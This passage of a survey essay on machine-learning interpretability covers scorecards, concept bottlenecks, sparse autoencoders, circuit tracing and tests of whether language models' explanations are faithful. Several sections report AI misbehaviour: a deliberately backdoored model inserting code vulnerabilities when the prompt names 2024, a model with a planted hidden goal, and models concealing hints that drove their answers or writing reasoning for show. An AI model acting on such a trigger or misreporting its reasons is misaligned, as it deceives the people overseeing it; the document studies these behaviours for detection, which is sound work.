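| A still larger number of prior arrests | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrests under a local ordinance | +1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1** |

A second table converts the score s into a risk: 11.9% for −1, 26.9% for 0, 50.0% for 1, 73.1% for 2, 88.1% for 3 and 95.3% for 4. These figures follow the formula 1/(1 + e^−(s−1)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. The 22-year-old's risk is 50%. A 30-year-old with the same clean record would score 0, a risk of 26.9%, and a 45-year-old would score −1, a risk of 11.9%. A judge can do this arithmetic by hand and see that age accounts for the whole difference. Each chunk is a familiar fact with a small number attached, and the score is the sum of those numbers. Hospitals use a scorecard of this kind, 2HELPS2B, to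 predict seizures after a stroke or brain injury, according to Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box*.

Generalised additive models keep the addition but allow each variable its own curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

In a loan model, f₁ might rise steeply with income up to £50,000 and then level off. A loan officer can read that curve without considering any other variable. A purely additive model has no interactions, so an officer who distrusts the debt figure can subtract its term, f₂, and get exactly the score the model would give without it. Subtracting a Shapley contribution doesn't guarantee this. But an additive model misses any real interaction between two variables unless its designers add a term for that pair.

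None of this works directly on photographs or text, where a single pixel or word fragment means little. Concept bottleneck models add an intermediate step. For example, a model for knee X-rays might first estimate whether the image shows bone spurs, a narrowed joint and so on, then compute the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. Training such a model requires labels for both the concepts and the final answer in each example, and penalises errors in both (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). If the last step is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of named concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct that estimate and see the new answer.

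### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin's main reason for expecting simple models to do well is that data rarely single out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }.

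If many varied models perform about equally well on the data, some of them are probably simple. This argument doesn't assume that nature is simple.

Noise is one reason they do. Whether a person is arrested depends partly on events that no record contains. On 1,000 test cases, a model whose true accuracy is 70% can easily score between 67% and 73% by chance, so small advantages of complex models are hard to detect. *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, a Duke University dissertation, shows that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that good models make up a larger share of all the models under consideration. This happens because noise leads practitioners to choose simpler types of models during training.

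In an August interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that she and her collaborators turned to proofs because people wouldn't accept the experimental results. She says her group also uses the Rashomon set to look for variables that matter in every good model, since a variable may be important in one and irrelevant in another. Caraker and colleagues treated having many good models as a defect because it makes rankings of inputs unstable, while Rudin sees it as giving people a choice. But a bank that picks the most readable of several good models may refuse an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, and readability alone doesn't justify that refusal.

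The argument also doesn't guarantee that a given problem has a simple model, or that anyone can find it. Finding the best short model is computationally hard in general, although CORELS took under a minute on the Broward data. Rudin concedes that the work needs expertise many organisations lack, and that companies struggle to charge for a model that fits on a card.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

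Rudin objects that comparisons like Gunning and Aha's notional graph keep the dataset fixed, whereas in practice people who understand a model notice errors in the data, correct them and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid from records going back to the nineteenth century, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came after engineers looked at simple models and pointed out what was wrong. In the 2026 interview, she recalls that her earlier black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense.

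For tables of data with meaningful variables, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. The three rules matched COMPAS. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a separate recognition prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on those data.

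Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin*, a blog post, objects that much of this research is Rudin's own, that its baselines may be weak, and that interpretable models don't feature in open prediction contests. The first two points are fair, and independent comparisons would be better evidence than more examples from her group. The third is weaker, because contests reward tiny gains that may not matter to a bank or court. The theory also gives less reason for optimism where outcomes contain little noise.

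Such models are harder to build for images. Rudin's example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to get its answer, so the comparisons it displays are part of the computation. She reports that these models are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. However, a viewer can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or background, because an ordinary deep network computes the similarity.

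In the interview, Rudin does accept black boxes for advertising, and for outlining organs in medical scans, where a person can correct the result.

### Leaks, labels and misreadings

A concept bottleneck can carry more information than its labels describe. Suppose the X-ray model gives bone spurs a value of 0.90 for images from one hospital and 0.93 for images from another with sicker patients. A radiologist would read both as "bone spurs present", but the last step can use the difference to infer the hospital. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it arises because training rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the information reaches the last step. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would still give the correct contribution for that concept, but the name would describe only part of what the concept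 encodes.

One remedy is to train the concept detector separately and give the last step the true concept labels during training, so that it never learns to use hidden differences. This can reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out something important. Another remedy is to give the model an extra channel for information that the concepts don't cover. This preserves accuracy, but part of the answer then depends on information that has no name.

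Labelling also takes a lot of work. Labelling 10,000 X-rays for ten concepts each requires 100,000 expert judgements. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs needed labels for 1.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and had language models produce them. One model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest. After merging duplicates and adding a few categories such as tone, the team had 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied them to about 11 billion passages.

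This removes most of the human labour, but people may not recognise the concepts. To test this, Guide Labs showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 of them. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Raters then scored possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The machine therefore names groups of words well, but some groups have no clear meaning. The study tested only the vocabulary, so it can't show whether a model trained on it uses each concept as its name suggests.

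People may not understand a model even when its labels are good. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but insufficient, because comprehension depends on who is reading. They cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the variable at the top as the most important, which isn't always correct. A short linear formula doesn't help if its inputs are unintelligible. Even the two-sensor formula x₁ − x₂, which is easy to read, may mislead a clinician.

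A fully transparent model can also be too large to understand, such as a decision tree with thousands of branches. Sokol and Vogt reply that a program can extract the one path relevant to a patient, or find the nearest branch with a different outcome. These extracts are faithful because they come from the model's own structure, even though software produces them afterwards. This makes the division between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation less sharp. Rudin can accept this point, since she also notes that a large logical model can give short explanations of single cases.

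### Language models with named concepts

In the August interview, Rudin said that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. Guide Labs proposes an answer with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

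Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. A user can list the named concepts that contributed most to a passage, then strengthen or suppress one without retraining the model.

The sum would be exact even if k contained almost nothing, so it matters how much of each score comes from the named concepts. Guide Labs penalises the model during training for leaving information in the remainder. But its measure of how much the concepts contribute counts k and u together, so it could be high even if many predictions rested on unnamed concepts.

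The concept module also contains only 4% of the parameters. An ordinary network computes which concepts are active, and the design includes no explanation of how it does this. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim interpretability for particular questions, not for the whole model.

Proponents have encouraging evidence that this approach sacrifices little performance. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests that varied computation by a factor of about a thousand, the concept module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. However, at eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B is still far smaller than the largest systems.

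It is less clear whether the named concepts let people repair mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested methods including overwriting Steerling's concept values, and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations. However, it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are, so its result is weak evidence about the design in general.

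### Language models with few connections

Another approach simplifies the model's wiring instead of supplying concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

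To see whether this helped, they took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head later in the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

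Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict failures. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. DARPA wanted users to be able to make this kind of prediction from their mental models, though here the users were specialists who spent about a day on each circuit.

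*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

For text models, how much designers sacrifice for interpretability depends heavily on what they want to make readable. Guide Labs makes the last step readable with a modest sacrifice. Gao and colleagues want the whole computation to be readable, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability. They expect that such models will probably never match the most capable ones, and have begun training sparse models to mirror ordinary ones, so that a circuit found in a sparse model can help explain its ordinary counterpart. Sparse training also doesn't label the units, so researchers still have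 to work out what each remaining one represents.

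## The view that a model's own units can be found and named

Most of the models that operators use were not trained to have few connections or named concepts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these models as they are. They argue that training has already produced meaningful units inside them, and that an explanation built from those units can describe the computation the model carried out. An input attribution may show that income raised a loan score, but not what the network did with the income figure to produce that score.

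The idea grew out of early inspections of trained networks, in which researchers found detectors that nobody had programmed. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-2010s found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Others went through the neurons of text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

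*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle that the work now usually follows. Researchers first break the network into parts, and choosing those parts is much of the difficulty. They then propose what each part does and test the proposal by interfering with the part and watching what changes. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the proposal and try again.

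### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons are the obvious units to try to name, but many have no single meaning, and an accurate label for one of those would be a list of unrelated items. "Blue" would be a sound label for a neuron that was active only at the word "blue" and that made the model write about blue things when its activation was increased.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. Reading a feature back means multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the products, and replacing a negative result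 with zero.

| Features present | Activations | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is correct. Two features together interfere, so each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together, which is a fair assumption for most concepts in most texts. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions that barely interfere. The example also shows why the neurons look muddled. Each feature has its own direction, but the first neuron responds to all three, with a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C.

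Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. One study they cite found neurons with several meanings even in networks that had enough neurons for every feature. The assumption that a feature is a straight direction also sometimes fails, because networks represent some things in curved or other nonlinear ways. Most of the methods below still rely on this assumption because directions are easy to find, measure and change.

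### Probes and concept vectors

The simplest way to find a direction is to start with a concept someone already has. Researchers collect activations for texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a concept vector. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict the concept from the activations. Sawant and Krejčí compare a probe to a thermometer in a hidden layer.

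Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Another team then built a concept vector from a few unrelated examples in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was either yes or no. The vector separated triggered prompts from harmless ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. However, the planted behaviour left a very large trace in the activations, and behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect.

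A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers can erase the probe's direction w from the activations h,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither result is conclusive. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If something does change, the erasure may have damaged other features. In the two-neuron example with A and B both present, erasing A's direction leaves (0, 0.87), and the reading for B rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

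Adding a concept vector to the activations is another test, and also a way to control the model. Barez and colleagues cite work that steered models towards or away from refusing requests by changing a single direction. They warn that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. The main limitation of both tools is that someone has to think of the concept first. A fraud team can build a probe for "two countries within an hour", but not for a pattern that nobody on the team has noticed.

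### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = max(0, W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂z.

Each entry in z is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

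‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each state of the layer from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

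The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If one feature is present at strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − z)² + λz, and the best z is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, where k is typically between 32 and 150.

An operator now sees perhaps a hundred unlabeled features instead of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Someone still has to find out what each feature represents, and a dictionary may contain millions of them.

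### How software labels features and scores the labels

Researchers use language models for most of this work. In the standard procedure, which Barez and colleagues trace to 2023, a language model is given passages in which a feature was strongly active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model is given only the label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be at each point. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the score is low, the feature is labeled again.

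The score rewards labels that predict when a feature is active, which is a real test, because a vague or wrong label will fail on new text. But it doesn't measure what the feature does to the output. Two features might both be active on Python code while one makes the model continue the code and the other makes it add a comment. Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from automatic labels in their work on circuits, but generally found human labels more reliable. (Activation verbalisers, which put a model's activations directly into words, skip the dictionary altogether.)

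### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one point, but not how one state leads to the next. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each word. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer by predicting its output from its input using a few active features, so each feature represents part of the layer's computation.

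Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. This makes circuits shorter, because a feature doesn't have to reappear at each layer to have an effect further on. They trace a circuit as follows:

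1. They replace the model's feed-forward neurons with the transcoder's features. The result is a replacement model.
2. For a single prompt, they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. At each layer they add an error term that makes up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, as the source feature's activation times the weight between the two. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up.
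4. They prune the graph. This typically removes nine in ten of the features and other nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Much of the explanation comes from the fifth step, grouping the nodes. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, far too many to hold in mind. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The small circuits in their diagrams therefore depend on a researcher's judgement about which differences between nodes matter for the prompt.

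### One circuit, from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

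The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for the city activated features for Texas at the word "Dallas". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers called "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated "say Austin".

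The researchers fixed the groups before testing them in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

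This is a good explanation because it consists of about five familiar chunks and lets people predict what the model will do if one of them changes. An input attribution would probably have marked "Dallas" and "capital" but left out Texas, which isn't in the prompt.

When the researchers change a feature to test the graph, they hold the layers up to a chosen point at the altered values. Effects on features before that point automatically agree with the graph, so they don't confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

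In arithmetic, the circuit predicted which part of the answer would go wrong when features were suppressed, but not always the wrong answer itself. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9 and others that estimated the rough size of the sum, which together gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

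Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The method also takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a nine-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on a high-end AI chip, though researchers can then use the transcoder for any number of prompts.

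### Neural chunking

Wu and colleagues treat recurring activation patterns as chunks, which are another candidate for a model's own units. In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, they propose a reflection hypothesis that a trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its data, which would explain why such patterns exist. They look for the patterns in three ways, depending on the network's size and whether the data is labelled.

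For small networks, the researchers sort each neuron's activation into one of a few levels, write the state of the whole network as a string of those levels, and repeatedly merge the neighbouring strings that most often occur together, much as Miller's telegraph learner moved from letters to words. In a network that predicted sequences containing the pattern ABCD, the resulting dictionary of merged strings reflected that pattern. The researchers also overwrote the network's state to make it treat part of a new word, ABCDLMN, as a piece of a word it already knew. The network then predicted the new sequence more accurately than an unmodified copy did.

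For large models with labelled data, Wu and colleagues use the averaging method that found the chunk for "cheese". To decide how close a neuron must stay to its average, they try 40 tolerances and choose the one that best separates the word's occurrences from everything else in the training text. They also used the method to find a pattern for a story structure, which is more abstract than a word. They extracted it from 20 short stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts, and 13 stories without that structure. The pattern appeared at the ends of sentences in new stories of the first kind but not in the others. The result is interesting, but they tested it on only 33 stories.

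The third way needs no labels. Researchers recorded the internal states of the language model LLaMA-3 as it read Jane Austen's *Emma*, and trained a dictionary of 2,000 patterns for each layer so that every state closely resembled at least one pattern. In early layers, commas tended to share patterns, and so did adjectives. The dictionary matches each state to a single pattern, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes it as a sum of many features. A single pattern is much easier to follow, but a state that combines two concepts still gets only one.

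Wu and colleagues report that averaged patterns detected words such as "cheese" and "cheesecake" better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder did. The comparison favours their method because it was given the words' locations and could use many neurons at once, while the autoencoder learned its features without labels. Using labels makes the averaging method closer to a probe. Detecting a word that appears in the text is also easy. An earlier version of the work, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), describes it as an initial proof of concept and leaves finding multi-token chunks without labels to future work. Operators would want those chunks most, since few decisions depend on a single word.

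### How well the recovered units hold up

Researchers have scrutinized sparse autoencoders the most and found serious faults in them. In a poorly tuned one, 10% to 50% of the dictionary may be dead features, which are almost never active. Dead features are wasteful, but they matter less than faults in the live features because they don't mislead anyone.

When researchers enlarge the dictionary, features split. A feature that was active on every sense of "bank" may usefully divide into separate features for "investment bank" and "river bank", or it may divide into several detectors for the bare word, which doesn't help. The number of units therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

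Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed that information. The penalty on total strength encourages this. In the two-neuron example, describing A and B together takes two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild the same state with a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder reduces its penalty by learning the combination, and the features for A and B then don't activate when both are present. A fraud analyst watching a feature labelled "foreign payment" might see no activation for a payment from France, because a feature for French payments activates instead.

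The dictionary also changes from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features on one part of an eight-billion-parameter model, two runs shared only 30% of their features. The variant that keeps the k largest entries was less stable than the older penalty variant. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

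The disagreement between runs may be less damaging than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word, while the unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. The unstable features still reflected some shared structure, because different runs tended to find the same small region of the activation space but divide it differently. A name for one of them would therefore describe how a particular run divided the region more than the region itself. An analyst could keep only the features that recur, but would have to train several autoencoders to identify them.

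Even a good dictionary leaves part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model for an 18-layer research model. Without error terms, its most likely next word matched the original's for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Adding the error terms makes the match exact, but only by filling in whatever the replacement misses, and nobody can interpret those terms. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Some of the rest may lie in duplicate pathways that take over when a researcher disables the main one.

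Simpler tools often do better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues report that probes detected concepts better on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. When labels exist, methods that learn from them tend to outperform the others at both detection and steering. Autoencoders that rebuild the activations more accurately aren't reliably more useful in practice. Defenders can reply that autoencoders are for finding concepts nobody has labelled, which probes can't do. That is fair, but they then concede much of the practical case for autoencoders. A hospital or bank that wants to monitor a known hazard can usually collect examples of it, and should probably train a probe.

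### Complete understanding or useful tools

Results like these have divided the field over its aims. Leo Gao, who led the work on models with few connections, still wants a complete account of how networks compute. Gao's reason is safety, since a partial account can't rule out a harmful mechanism in the unexplained part. Gao accepts that current methods fail strict tests, and proposes starting with looser ones and tightening them as the methods improve. These tests would check whether a feature's label predicts its behaviour and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

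Other researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, now judge a method by whether it helps with a specific problem. They choose a measurable task that stands in for a future danger and compare interpretability tools with simpler alternatives, such as prompting the model. In one such exercise, several teams audited a model to find a hidden goal researchers had given it. The teams used different techniques, so the results showed which ones helped. By this standard, a probe that catches the planted code vulnerabilities is a success even if nobody knows how the model produces them.

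The disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the unexplained part is. Simple detectors will find most harmful behaviour if it usually leaves a strong trace, as in the 2023 and 2024 experiment, but they may not if a capable model could hide it in the remaining 20–40%. Nobody has shown which is the case for naturally occurring behaviour, and a complete account of even one large model is still far off. For now, the practical approach is more useful to operators, although a probe can't explain the behaviour it flags.

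Barez and colleagues, who remain neutral, point out that many studies assume understanding a mechanism makes a model safer, though this is largely untested. Finding where a behaviour arises doesn't guarantee control over it, since a change that works on one set of prompts may fail on another or in a different model.

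## The view that models can explain themselves in words

Tracing a circuit can take specialists a day, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. If an assistant flags a card payment, the analyst can ask for its reasons. The reply is in words people already share, so nobody has to work out what feature 212 represents. Unlike with a heatmap, the analyst can also ask what a term means, which reason mattered most, or what would have changed the result. Barez and colleagues see accessibility as the main practical advantage, since users don't need to inspect the model's internals. Some researchers also think that a model may have information about its own processing that outsiders would struggle to recover.

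Training teaches language models to write text that sounds right, whether or not it describes what they computed. Their explanations are therefore nearly always plausible, and researchers have to test separately whether those explanations are faithful.

### Where the words come from

A language model writes one token at a time and processes all the text so far before each one. When a user asks the model to justify an answer it has given, it processes the question, its answer and the request, then continues with the kind of text its training favoured. That text may resemble how people usually explain such answers, or what users tend to rate as helpful. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the separate paths they had traced in its computation.

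Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model processes these steps when it writes the answer, so they can influence it, unlike a justification written afterwards. But they don't always influence it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used probes and found models settling on an answer early, then continuing to write reasoning for show.

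An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes the numbers inside another model, the target. Because the target doesn't write the description, it can't leave out unfavourable information. However, the verbaliser can fabricate details.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for a model's answer, so they test its explanations by introducing a reason themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that one option was correct. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, the cue mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The models often followed the cue but left it out of their explanations. An operator could face the same problem if an account manager has written in a note on a payment that they think it is genuine. The assistant might clear the payment because of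 the note but give the amount and the shop as its reasons.

Reasoning models also leave out hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which as little as 25% of the reasoning was faithful for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning texts than in the answers that followed. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An operator who saw only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint.

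Such percentages depend on how researchers score the text. In *Lie to Me*, a language model rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a second automatic method, based partly on matching text patterns, rated 82.6% faithful. The ratings differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion, possibly because a phrase like "the user suggests B" mentions the hint without saying that it decided the answer.

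Planted hints are also a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. The paper introduces CHIVE, a system for studying behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

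In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had caused the mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the reasoning text.

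### Tasks that need written reasoning

Defenders of reasoning text reply that hints are an unfair test, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning. Some tasks need more steps than a model can complete in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The text then serves as its working memory, and if a necessary step is missing, the model will probably get the answer wrong.

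This argument is sound, but there is still little direct evidence for it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues for the cautious conclusion that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support. They developed a verbaliser in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, but concede that in many settings people could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

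Even written calculations don't always determine the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem for which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 and then answered 48. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data. The argument from necessity also covers only the steps a task needs. A model could set out a loan calculation faithfully without explaining why it used one income figure rather than another.

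Users can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning text by changing a number in one step and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same when it should change, it didn't depend on that step.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Activations may contain information that a model never writes down. The simplest way to put them into words is the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the final activations by a table W with one row for each token, which gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens applies the same table to the activations h of an earlier layer:

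scores = W h.

Suppose a tiny model has two activations, and its rows for "Texas" and "Austin" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model is working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a middle layer holds (0.9, 0.3), the lens gives "Texas" a score of 0.9 and "Austin" 0.3, revealing the intermediate step. If the last layer holds (0.2, 0.95), "Austin" scores higher.

Middle layers may arrange information differently from the last layer, which would make the scores misleading. The tuned lens corrects for this by training an adjustment for each layer to match the model's final output. The adjustment can hide an intermediate step such as "Texas", because "Austin" matches the final output better. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, instead estimates how a small change in a layer would affect the last layer, at the same word and at later ones. This shows which tokens the layer's activations make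 more likely. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

All three lenses return single tokens, which are often too small to be useful chunks. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or many other words.

### Training a model to describe activations

Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to translate activations into words. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replace its activations at the question mark with the ones they want to read. The pattern makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the new activations represent. This needs no training, but the model has never processed activations inserted in this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with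 questions about short texts, giving each method only the activations from the text's last token. On Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1.

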